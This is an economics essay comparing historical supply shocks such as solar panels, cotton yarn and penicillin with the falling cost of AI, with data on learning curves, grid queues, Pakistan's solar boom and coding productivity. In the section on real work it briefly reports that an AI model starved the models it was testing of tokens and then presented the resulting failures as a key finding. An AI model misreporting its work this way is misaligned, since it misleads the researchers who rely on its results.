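Doubling *Q* multiplies the price by 2^(−*b*), so the percentage fall, or learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). Between 1975 and 1976 total capacity doubled from 0.54 to 1.08 megawatts and the price fell from $115.28 to $86.73, a learning rate of 25 percent (*b* = 0.41). By 2022 capacity had doubled almost 20 more times, and the price had fallen by an average of 25 percent with each doubling.

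The curve links price to total output, so the yearly fall in price depends on how quickly total output doubles. In the 1970s the industry was so small that it could double its total output in a year. Manufacturers have now shipped 3,178 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts). At the 2025 rate of 706 GW a year, the next doubling would take four and a half years. At VDMA's learning rate of 26 percent, the price would then fall by only about 6.5 percent a year.

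Actual prices have often differed from the curve. They barely changed between 2004 and 2008, when purified silicon was scarce, although total capacity grew almost fivefold. They then fell 77 percent in four years. Recent prices partly reflect a glut, since factories could make about twice as many panels in 2025 as they shipped.

The learning curve alone can't show that production lowers costs, because lower prices also increase sales. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* describes a test by François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer, who studied military equipment in the Second World War, when orders depended on the war and not on prices. Costs fell faster as production surged and more slowly once demand shrank. If solar panels work the same way, early buyers lowered the price for later ones. German electricity customers bore much of the cost of that early buying, because they paid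 for generous solar subsidies through their bills from 2000.

### From 1 to 10 percent of world electricity

The table shows solar output in terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours). The annual figures come from *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) by Ember, a British energy think tank. The shares for 2022 to 2024 are approximate, calculated from Ember's figures for output and growth. The last row comes from pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026).

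| Period | Solar output (TWh) | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 256 | 1.1 percent |
| 2022 | 1,333 | 4.6 percent |
| 2023 | 1,663 | 5.6 percent |
| 2024 | 2,142 | 6.9 percent |
| 2025 | 2,778 | 8.7 percent |
| First half of 2026 | 1,564 | just over 10 percent |

Solar generation grew by 30 percent in 2025, the fastest rate in eight years, and the increase met three-quarters of the growth in electricity demand. Generation from fossil fuels fell by only 0.2 percent, so the new panels mostly added to the electricity supply rather than replacing fossil fuels.

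Forecasters repeatedly underestimated how fast solar would grow. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would have 244 GW of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, according to Gapminder's figures. The agency's main projections assumed few new policies, so they were not pure predictions, but for years its later editions also projected that annual installations would level off, and they kept rising. Estimates of the learning rate were also too low. VDMA put it at 21 percent in 2016, according to pv magazine's *7th ITRPV* (2016), and has since raised it to 26 percent because prices fell faster than the earlier curve implied.

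Solar's record is a reason not to assume that a cheap input must spread slowly. Energy forecasts have also been too optimistic. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", a phrase Altman later applied to intelligence. According to Ember, nuclear plants supplied 8.9 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, about the same share as solar panels.

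Solar's share of world electricity doubled about every 3.4 years between 2015 and 2025. At that pace it would pass half around 2034. There are good reasons to expect a slowdown before then, but forecasters in 2009 also had reasons for predicting slower growth than occurred.

### The other costs of a solar plant

The average large solar plant that opened in 2024 cost $691 per kilowatt to build, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA 2025). At late-2024 market prices, the panels would have cost about $80 per kilowatt, or 12 percent of the total. The rest went to inverters, frames, cables, labour, land, permits and the grid connection. Free panels would therefore make a plant only about 12 percent cheaper today, whereas in 2010, when a plant cost roughly $5,300 per kilowatt, they would have made it at least 40 percent cheaper.

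The other costs have fallen too, partly because more efficient panels need less land and fewer frames for the same output. But progress has slowed. IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) finds that electricity from new solar plants cost an average of $44 per megawatt-hour, including construction, the same as the year before.

The cost of solar electricity also varies by country. In the United States it rose from $59 to $70 per megawatt-hour in 2024, when the world average was $43, according to PV Tech's *IRENA*. American tariffs on imported panels account for some of the gap, and higher labour and development costs account for more of it.

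A household's electricity bill falls by a smaller percentage than the cost of generation, because the bill also covers power lines, meters, maintenance and often taxes. If generation makes up 40 percent of a bill and solar power halves that part, the household saves 20 percent, or less if the utility has to build new lines to reach the solar plants.

### Waiting for a grid connection

A developer who wants to connect a large power plant to the grid in the United States must first join an interconnection queue. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) explains that the grid operator studies how the plant would affect the network, decides what new equipment is needed and assigns the cost. A developer who gets a large bill may drop out, and the operator may then have to redo the studies for other projects.

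At the end of 2025, 2,061 GW of projects were waiting to connect to the American grid, including 773 GW of solar, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by the American Public Power Association. That is more than the capacity of all existing American power plants. By then, developers had withdrawn 75 percent of the capacity they proposed between 2000 and 2020, and only 13 percent was operating. In regions with data, completed projects typically began operating more than five years after they first requested a connection.

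The queue overstates how much power the grid is holding back. Many developers apply before they have land, permits or a buyer, and some apply for several sites but intend to build on only one. The queue has also begun to shrink, from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 1,919 GW in June 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Developers still withdraw more than 40 percent of capacity after signing a connection agreement. The American solar industry association's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (SEIA, 2026) estimates that permitting problems affect 30 percent of early-stage projects. It forecasts that annual solar additions will stay flat for five years, even as data centres and other users need more power.

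### Midday and evening

In the first half of 2026, solar panels met more than a quarter of world electricity demand between 11:00 and 14:00 and almost none between 20:00 and 05:00. In Chile they met 71 percent at midday, but 26 percent over the whole day.

Solar plants burn no fuel, so their owners gain from selling at almost any price above zero. On sunny days with low demand, wholesale prices in Germany and several other countries fall to zero. They can turn negative because some owners of coal and nuclear plants would rather pay buyers for a few hours than shut down and restart. Each new solar plant adds to the midday surplus and lowers the income of existing ones. If a plant needs $44 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs but sells half its output at zero and half at $70, it earns an average of $35 and loses money. Developers may therefore stop building while evening power is still expensive.

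Batteries can move midday power to the evening. The average cost of an installed system fell by 95 percent between 2010 and 2025, to $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage, pv magazine reports. Ember estimates that the batteries installed in 2021 could shift 4 percent of that year's new solar output to other hours, while those installed in 2026 could shift 34 percent. In California, solar power and batteries together met more than a quarter of demand between 19:00 and 21:00 in the first half of 2026, up from 6.8 percent three years earlier. Storing summer power for the winter remains far more expensive, because a battery used once a year has to recover its cost from very few sales.

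### Pakistan's solar boom

In Pakistan, households and firms bought panels without waiting for the grid to improve. Electricity bills had risen by 155 percent since 2021, according to Renewables First's *Chinese solar panel imports to Pakistan are soaring this year* (2025), and power cuts were common. Businesses and larger households paid 10 to 18 US cents per kilowatt-hour for grid power, while the Payne Institute's *Pakistan's Solar Surge* puts the cost of rooftop solar at about 5 cents. Pakistan imported 17 GW of panels in 2024, twice as much as in 2023. *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* (Jones, Imran and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese customs data to show that China had shipped Pakistan a total of 47 GW by June 2025.

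Most owners of solar panels in Pakistan never registered them, so nobody knows how much solar capacity is in use. One estimate from satellite images gives 27.5 GW, and another from interviews with 5,300 households and businesses gives 33 GW. Jones and colleagues use 38 GW for June 2025. They estimate that 27 GW of this was installed within two years, which equals the capacity of all the country's coal, gas and oil plants. By comparison, one 525 MW gas plant at Nandipur took eight years to go from government approval to operation.

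The table shows their estimates for the two years to June 2025.

| Users | Solar output (TWh) | Change in use of grid power | Change in total electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 7 to 23 | +6 percent | +32 percent |
| Industry | 4 to 13 | −6 percent | +22 percent |
| Shops and offices | 1 to 4 | +8 percent | +39 percent |
| Farms | 3 to 11 | −38 percent | +34 percent |

Solar's share of Pakistan's electricity rose from 10 to 28 percent and total electricity use grew by 21 percent, while generation for the grid fell by 3 percent. The solar figures are probably too high, because the 51 TWh estimated for the final year is about what 38 GW would produce in a full twelve months, and many of the panels were installed during that year. Ember's annual review puts solar's share at 18.8 percent in 2025.

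On either estimate, much of the solar power went to new uses, such as fans, air conditioners and irrigation pumps. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of irrigation wells with solar pumps rose from almost zero to 61 percent, while the share with diesel pumps fell from 79 to 28 percent. Farmers now pump more water because pumping costs them so little, and groundwater may become the next bottleneck. The economy grew by only 5.2 percent over the two years, so the boom had no obvious effect on total output, though GDP largely excludes the comfort of a cooler house or a day without power cuts.

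### Limits of physics and limits of permission

An American solar developer may wait five years to connect the same kind of panel that a Pakistani shopkeeper can put on a roof and use immediately. Some of that wait has a physical cause. A large plant sends its power through shared lines, and someone has to check that it won't overload them, whereas the shopkeeper uses the power on the spot.

Texas helps show how much of the delay comes from the rules. Its grid is subject to the same physics as the rest of the country's, but its operator lets plants connect before all the network upgrades are finished if they accept that they may have to cut output when lines are full. According to a bill summary from the Senate Energy Committee, Texas connects projects about two years faster than other states. A study described in PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues*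 attributes this partly to the state's exemption from federal connection procedures. The study also found that the average connection process across the United States lengthened from 33 months in 2010 to 56 months in 2023. The number of requests grew and spare room on the lines shrank in those years, though the panels themselves did not become harder to connect.

Pakistan's solar buyers avoided the queue, but most still depend on the grid in the evening. Demand on the grid is now weak at midday and rises sharply in the evening. During the 2026 fuel crisis, after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, solar panels largely met daytime demand, but the government brought back evening power cuts. No change in the rules could have prevented that shortage without more batteries or fuel. Jones and colleagues note that supplying a building with solar power around the clock requires spending more on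 batteries than on panels, which many Pakistani households can't afford.

### The customers who stayed on the grid

About 18 percent of Pakistani households have solar panels, and most of those households are better off than average. Tenants, people in flats and families without savings mostly still depend on the grid. The grid's lines and power station loans cost almost the same however much electricity it sells.

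In an invented example, 100 customers each pay 10 rupees towards these fixed costs and 10 rupees for fuel. If 20 of them leave, the other 80 must each pay 12.5 rupees towards the fixed costs, and their bills rise from 20 to 22.5 rupees. The higher price gives more customers a reason to leave. In Pakistan this effect has been small so far, since a 3 percent fall in grid output raises the fixed cost per unit by only about 3 percent. But the customers who buy less tend to be those who paid the highest rates, and those rates had helped to keep prices low for poor households.

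Payments to solar owners added to the burden. Under net metering, a household could send a unit of power to the grid at noon and take one back free in the evening, although the evening unit cost more to supply. The World Resources Institute notes that the scheme paid owners more than the value of the fuel they saved. In March 2025 the government, which wanted to cut the payments, estimated that net metering had shifted 159 billion rupees of costs to other customers. Spread over a year's grid sales, that is about 1.5 rupees per unit, on top of a typical price of around 40 rupees.

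Cheap American wheat hurt Europeans who grew wheat or owned the land it grew on. Cheap solar panels can also hurt electricity customers who don't have them, because those who switch to solar pay less toward the existing power system and leave more of its costs to everyone else. Early in 2026 Pakistan switched to net billing, which pays solar owners less for the power they export. Jones and colleagues expect many owners to respond by buying batteries and using more of their own power, which would leave the grid with even fewer sales to cover its costs.

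## The falling price of AI since 2020

By one recent measure, the cost of getting AI to perform at a given level falls 99 percent in less than two years. The price of solar panels took from 1975 until about 2012 to fall that far.

The current boom began with large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write text or computer code on request. OpenAI announced one called GPT-3 in 2020, opened it fully to customers in November 2021 and launched the chatbot ChatGPT a year later. If the breakthrough dates from 2020, six years have passed, which is long enough to measure the price lag and look for early signs of the other three lags.

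### The price of a fixed capability

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. Token prices alone are a poor guide to cost, because tokens from a better model are worth more and newer "reasoning" models may write thousands of them before answering. Researchers therefore often measure the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models.

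Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model used on three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions, AIME of competition mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified of faults in real software that the model has to repair. The researchers left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, then fitted this equation to the rest:

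log(cost of running the benchmark) = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × time

The coefficient *c* shows how fast the cost falls among models with the same score. Each year the cost fell 5.3-fold on the science questions, 11.7-fold on mathematics and 4.7-fold on software repair. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. The software figure is based on only 13 data points, and its margin of error includes the possibility of no fall.

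Competition explains part of the decline, as it did for yarn once rivals could copy Arkwright's machine. Anyone can download and run an "open-weight" model, so its sellers can't charge much more than it costs to run. Among these models, the cost of achieving a given mathematics score fell only 4.7-fold a year. Chips with the same performance also got about 30 percent cheaper each year. After allowing for both, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining fall, roughly threefold a year, to better methods of building and running models.

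Roodman and Bye (2026) give a more recent and higher estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents. Costs fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early decline is faster because companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before others catch up.

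They also compared AI with DNA sequencing, computing, lithium batteries and electricity. The table converts those comparisons to annual rates and adds four of the earlier episodes. The penicillin and aluminium prices are not adjusted for inflation, but they fell so fast that adjusting them would make little difference.

| Input | Average fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 92 percent |
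| Penicillin, 1943–46 | 66 percent |
| DNA sequencing | 47 percent |
| Computing | 35 percent |
| Aluminium, 1887–95 | 28 percent |
| Fine cotton yarn, late 1780s to late 1790s | 17 percent |
| Lithium batteries | 13 percent |
| Solar panels, 1975–2022 | 12 percent |
| Electricity, century to 1973 | 5 percent |

Coarser evidence suggests that the price of AI has fallen about 13-fold a year since late 2021. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about 11 months, so the price lag, counted from 2020, was only about two years. Wartime penicillin became cheap faster than any of the technologies in Roodman and Bye's comparison, but still much more slowly than AI.

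### Why the estimates disagree

The measured fall in the price of AI depends heavily on what counts as the same amount of AI. This is harder to define than an amount of penicillin, because a gram of penicillin cured the same infections in 1946 as in 1943.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) compares several methods of measuring changes in AI prices, using 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. Statistical agencies usually track the price of an identical product from month to month. By that method, AI prices fell only about 10 percent a year in 2025–26, because sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one. When Zhu used benchmark scores to adjust for quality, prices roughly halved each year. But the cost of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

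Zhu's quality-adjusted index covers the whole market, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score. This difference may explain much of the gap between a twofold and a 13-fold fall. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the estimated rate by two-thirds.

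Buyers who always want the best model face rising costs. In a March 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the top-scoring model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. They explain that if computation gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the total cost rises tenfold.

| What the measure holds constant | Source | Change in cost per year |
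|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, using the cheapest model | Roodman and Bye | 13-fold fall |
| Benchmark score, using the most cost-effective models | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold fall |
| Average quality of models on sale | Zhu | about a twofold fall |
| The particular model | Zhu | 10 percent fall |
| A completed task | Zhu | no fall |
| Having the top-scoring model | Gundlach and colleagues | 3- to 18-fold rise |

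Altman's tenfold annual fall therefore fairly describes the cost of reaching a fixed score, but not what firms pay to keep up with the latest models. Many tasks don't need those models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that for many tasks Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model in November 2026, is already not worth its price.

### From a test score to a finished job

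Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, whereas office work often has no single right answer. Companies also sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) therefore gave models some of the regular work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. They graded the results by the standards they apply to staff.

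The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected each piece of this work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

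AI has nevertheless improved quickly at paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a test of AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work. When the test came out, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, completed 15.8 percent. Epoch AI has also begun automating some of its chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable simple chart on the first try.

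Until a model is that reliable, someone has to check its work. If each attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *r*, and a fraction *p* of attempts passes, a finished job costs on average

(*c* + *r*) / *p*

This assumes that the checker finds every fault and failed attempts are worthless. Suppose an attempt costs $1, checking it costs $20, and half of the attempts pass. A finished job then costs $42. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the job still costs about $40. If the pass rate rises to 90 percent instead, the job costs about $23. A firm in this position gains far more from a better model than from a cheaper one, and may pay more for it.

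### Who uses AI

Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. People with a phone or computer need no new equipment to start using it. For those who prefer to run a model at home, Epoch AI found that the best open models for a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the leading ones.

Firms have moved more slowly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by US Federal Reserve staff, reports that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms still use it lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June 2026. After six years, then, most firms have yet to use AI more than lightly, but electric motors took about 35 years to provide half of factory power.

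### More code than software

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting, roughly doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. The researchers estimate that AI accounts for only part of this increase, although they think their method understates its effect.

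Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. It was therefore spending more than ten times as much on the tool for each pull request. At Roodman and Bye's rate, the price of a fixed capability fell nearly sevenfold over the same nine months. Even $856 a month is a small addition to a developer's salary, so the extra output may well have been worth the money.

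*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a larger study, traced how much of the extra code reached users. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar ones and compared their work before and after adoption. The effects in the table are cumulative, so each new type of tool adds to the effect of earlier ones.

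| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Saved code changes, with autocomplete | 40 percent |
| Saved code changes, adding interactive coding agents | 140 percent |
| Saved code changes, adding autonomous agents | 180 percent |
| Software projects | 50 percent |
| Software releases | 30 percent |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links. People still have to do some of the work between writing code and releasing a product, and they haven't sped up as much. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so the two are strong complements.

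The formula for complementary tasks gives a rough measure of this bottleneck. Suppose producing a release takes only two tasks, coding and everything else, with σ = 0.25. If 180 percent more coding yields 30 percent more releases, coding must have made up about 57 percent of the original cost. Free and unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 33 percent, hardly more than the 30 percent already achieved. If all the effort that once went into coding moved to the remaining work, releases could triple from their original level. Developers have presumably moved some of their time already, so the true limits are uncertain, but further cuts in the price of coding would by themselves add few releases.

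Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. These marketplaces don't include software that companies write for internal use, so the study may miss some of the benefit. Still, a new app has little value if it only competes for the time people already spend on their phones.

### Early effects on jobs

The effects on employment are also small so far. Carollo and colleagues describe them as somewhat mixed, with signs of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the transition to come later.

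The tests of office work suggest that job losses have started slowly partly because a firm can't simply cut a job while a person still has to check and correct the model's output. But large losses could still come later. British households began to feel the loss of hand spinning only in the 1780s, more than ten years after Arkwright's patent.

### Building AI and using it

AI has affected total output so far mainly through companies' spending on building it. The United States spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened if this spending had stayed on its 2015–22 trend.

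By the third quarter of 2026, extra spending of 1.3 percent of GDP had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, mainly because of imports. When a company buys a $1 million server from abroad, national accounts add $1 million to investment and subtract the same amount for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. Furman assumes that imports supply 75 percent of the extra investment. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found the same pattern in the first three quarters of 2025, when AI spending greatly increased demand but added less to GDP growth once they allowed for imports.

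Rising share prices during the boom also made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Adding this effect brings Furman's total to 0.6 percent of GDP. He warns that other models could produce different results, and that losing the stock market gains could undo much of the increase.

These figures describe demand for chips and buildings. They exclude the goods and services people produce with AI, which the claim of abundance is about. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in American productivity growth mostly began before today's AI tools were widely used.

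*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points to a similar conclusion. Output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But total factor productivity grew by just 0.07 percent after the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusted it for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment. Hidden investment of the kind behind the productivity J-curve may be holding the figures down, and a single year's estimate can be far off. Still, after six years AI has had no clear effect on total output through higher productivity, so there has been little extra output that could have raised typical wages.

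### Chips, phones and electricity

Building data centres takes equipment and materials that other buyers also want. Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), he calculates that planned American projects would require $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That is a larger share than the country spent on building canals, railways or its electric power system during their booms.

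According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, yet buyers still want more chips than manufacturers can make. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and some other goods that data centres need have become more expensive, and they think prices may rise further while the shortage lasts.

Phones and ordinary computers need memory chips too. If manufacturers pass on the higher cost of memory, some buyers will pay more and others will keep their old devices. But a family that can't afford its first smartphone can't use even a very cheap chatbot.

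Electricity is a more local problem. World solar output grew by more than 600 TWh in 2025, but a solar farm in China can't power a data centre in Virginia. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that access to reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matters as much to the growth of AI as progress in models and chips. The planned American data centres, if completed, would add as much electricity demand as all the country's homes have now.

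Data centres, like large solar plants, rely on shared power lines, so their developers may also have to wait for new ones. If utilities need more lines and power stations to meet the demand, other customers may pay part of the cost. American spending on building power facilities, including those for oil and gas, rose 6 percent in the past year, and Furman thinks some of it is probably meant for data centres.

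### Does AI raise or lower inflation?

In 2026 AI was adding to American inflation. Carollo and colleagues found that higher prices for memory chips, other data centre inputs and software had raised headline inflation, the rate for all goods and services. Some of the rise in software prices may reflect new AI features, in which case buyers are getting a better product for the extra money.

An input can get 92 percent cheaper in a year without lowering the price level if it is a small share of spending and other prices rise. A hypothetical household might spend 0.2 percent of its budget on AI and 1 percent on phones and computers. A 92 percent fall in the price of AI would lower the household's cost of living by about 0.18 percent, but a 30 percent rise in the price of devices would raise it by 0.3 percent. If statisticians follow each AI model's list price, which falls by only 10 percent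 a year, they record a saving of just 0.02 percent. If the household always subscribes to the best model for the same monthly fee, its spending on AI doesn't fall at all, though it gets a better service.

AI could still lower inflation later. Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and firms that can produce more with the same workers and equipment can charge less. But companies pay for data centres years before the economy gets most of the benefit.

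Furman similarly distinguishes between demand and supply. The AI boom has increased demand in an economy that already had full employment and inflation above the Federal Reserve's target. To control inflation, the central bank has to keep interest rates higher than it otherwise would, which discourages other borrowers, especially in housing. Private investment in everything except data centres, computers and communications equipment is now 16.1 percent of GDP, 0.7 percentage points lower than in 2023–24, and spending on factory construction fell by 22 percent in the past year. Interest rates are only one possible reason for these declines, but the AI boom may already be making mortgages taken out in 2026 more expensive, including for families that don't use AI.

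## What made some shocks fast and others slow

AI became ten times cheaper in about two years, faster than almost any earlier input. We can infer little from this about when incomes will rise, because in past episodes the later lags ranged from a few years to most of a century. The table compares these lags, in years from the date in the first column. "None" means researchers have found no visible effect, and "n.d." means the evidence doesn't support a date.

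| Shock | Price | Majority use | Total output | Typical incomes | Cost share at the start | Drop-in? | Physical bottleneck | Institutional bottleneck | Distributional bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver (1545) | n.d. | 16, at London's mint | 6–9, then fades | n.d. | Not applicable | Yes | Refining the ore | Few | Few |
| Cotton yarn (1769) | 25 to over 35 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 64% of calico | Yarn yes, machines no | Weaving, raw cotton, capital | Arkwright's patent | Spinners' protests, ineffective |
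| Foreign grain (1870) | 25 | 10–20, in Britain | n.d. | n.d. | High, no firm figure | Yes | Railways and steamships | Few | Landowners' tariffs |
| Alizarin (1868) | A few | 5–15 | None | None | Under 1% of dyed goods | Yes | Expensive bromine | Patents | Few |
| Indigo (1880) | 17 | 22–26 | None | None | Under 1% of dyed goods | Yes | Cheap starting material | Few | Planters' protests, ineffective |
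| Aluminium (1886) | 9–11 | 35–73, by industry | None | None | Near zero | No | Alloys, tools, electricity | Hall's patent | Few |
| Penicillin (1941) | 5 | 4, in the US | None | n.d. | Near zero | Yes | Yields in deep tanks | Pursuit of patents | Armed forces came first |
| Electric motors (1882) | 35 | 35 | 40 | n.d. | 0.5–3% of factory costs | No | Old plants, power networks | Factory layout | Few |
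| Computers (1971) | 5 | 25 | 24 | n.d. | 2% of business capital | No | Few | Training and reorganisation | Few |
| Solar panels (1975) | 15 | Not reached after 51 | None | None | Over 40% of a plant (2010) | At midday | Storage and power lines | Connection rules | Other customers bear grid costs |

The entries are rough. By the end of the price lag, aluminium, penicillin and solar panels had each become at least about 90 percent cheaper, but electricity had become only about two-thirds cheaper. The figure for computers is calculated as if prices fell at their long-run rate of 35 percent a year.

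The delay between new silver and higher output is an average across many changes in supply. Palma (2019), in *The Real Effects of Monetary Expansions*, compared American mine production with output and prices in six European countries between 1531 and 1790. Extra production equal to 10 percent of Europe's stock of precious metals raised real output by up to 0.9 percent, and this effect peaked six to nine years later. Prices then caught up and the gain shrank.

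### Price falls and cost shares

As aluminium showed, a steep fall in price doesn't guarantee fast adoption. Users switch when the price has fallen far enough for them to gain by it. A fall of a few percent may be enough for a dye identical to the one it replaces, but even a tenfold fall may not be enough for a metal that needs new alloys and tools.

Cost share doesn't explain adoption speed either, since dyers switched quickly to save on an input worth less than 1 percent of their product's value. It better predicts the effect on total output: dyes, aluminium and penicillin all had tiny cost shares, and none visibly changed national output. Electric power was the exception. It made up at most 3 percent of factory costs but contributed to the productivity surge of the 1920s because factories changed their layout.

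### Who has to reorganise

Whether users had to reorganise separates fast adoption from slow better than any other factor in the table. The gap between the price lag and the use lag is the clearest measure of adoption speed, because it excludes the years spent making the input cheap. Dyers took 5 to 9 years to switch once synthetic indigo was competitive, and doctors used penicillin as fast as factories could make it. Computers took about 20 years after a large price fall to reach majority use at work, and aluminium took at least 24 years to reach car makers in quantity.

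Machine spinning moved work from cottages to mills, about as thorough a reorganisation as any in the table, yet machines spun most British cotton within 20 years. New firms took the hand spinners' market, so the hand spinners didn't have to reorganise. Even the first machines multiplied output per worker by three to six, which gave the new firms a large advantage. Electrification raised output per worker by only about 10 percent in North Carolina's cotton mills, so a steam-powered mill could survive for years alongside electric ones. Reorganisation is slowest when existing firms have to do it themselves and can stay in business while they wait.

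Solar panels are a different kind of exception because they require no reorganisation but can't replace other power stations in the evening. An input that can do only part of a job may spread quickly through that part and then stop spreading.

### Equipment, permission and opposition

Electric motors spread slowly partly because factories already had long-lived steam plants. Handlooms were much cheaper than steam plants, but tens of thousands of weavers still used them 47 years after Horrocks patented his power loom. Many stayed in the trade because their skill was of little use elsewhere.

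Permits can also cause long delays, as they do for American solar farms, but only when getting one takes longer than the other steps. Penicillin reached American civilians within four years even though the government tested every batch. Aluminium's users needed no approval, but it still took decades to spread.

Opponents of a supply shock succeeded when they had influence over a government that could act. German and French landowners and farmers got wheat tariffs, but indigo planters and hand spinners got no such protection. Opposition can't explain why aluminium, motors and computers spread slowly, because they had no powerful opponents.

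Governments helped shocks spread faster when people wanted a product but supply or a shared network was missing, as with penicillin in the United States and the electricity grid in Britain. But shocks could also spread quickly without much state coordination, as with synthetic indigo and Pakistan's solar panels.

### Sudden for some people, slow for the economy

A shock can ruin one group while national figures barely move. Suppose a group earns 5 percent of a country's income and loses all of it over 20 years, while everyone else's income grows by 0.5 percent a year. Total income still rises by 5 percent.

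Hand spinning came close to this. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* estimates that spinning employed up to 20 percent of women and children by about 1770. Schneider calculates that, after allowing for the new textile factories, about 7.5 percent of the British population would have had to find other kinds of work. Growth in British output per worker hardly sped up in those decades. Wages eventually caught up with productivity, but Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, quoted in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), note that by many estimates this took longer than an average working lifetime.

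Mechanisation harmed bootmakers less. Research described in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) used more than 170 million individual records from the British censuses of 1851 to 1911 to follow the English trade. About 152,000 artisans' jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. Few working bootmakers lost their jobs, and the old trade shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it.

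Whether workers lose their jobs depends partly on how fast their trade shrinks compared with normal turnover. If 3 percent of workers retire each year and nobody replaces them, a trade shrinks by half in about 23 years without any dismissals. Cotton spinning changed faster than that. Even a slow decline can hurt young people who would have entered the trade, and unemployment figures for experienced workers won't show it.

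### Adoption lags around the world

A few famous episodes can mislead, so broader data are a useful check. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. This lag is the time until a country begins to use the technology, not until most of its people do, so it isn't comparable with the majority-use column.

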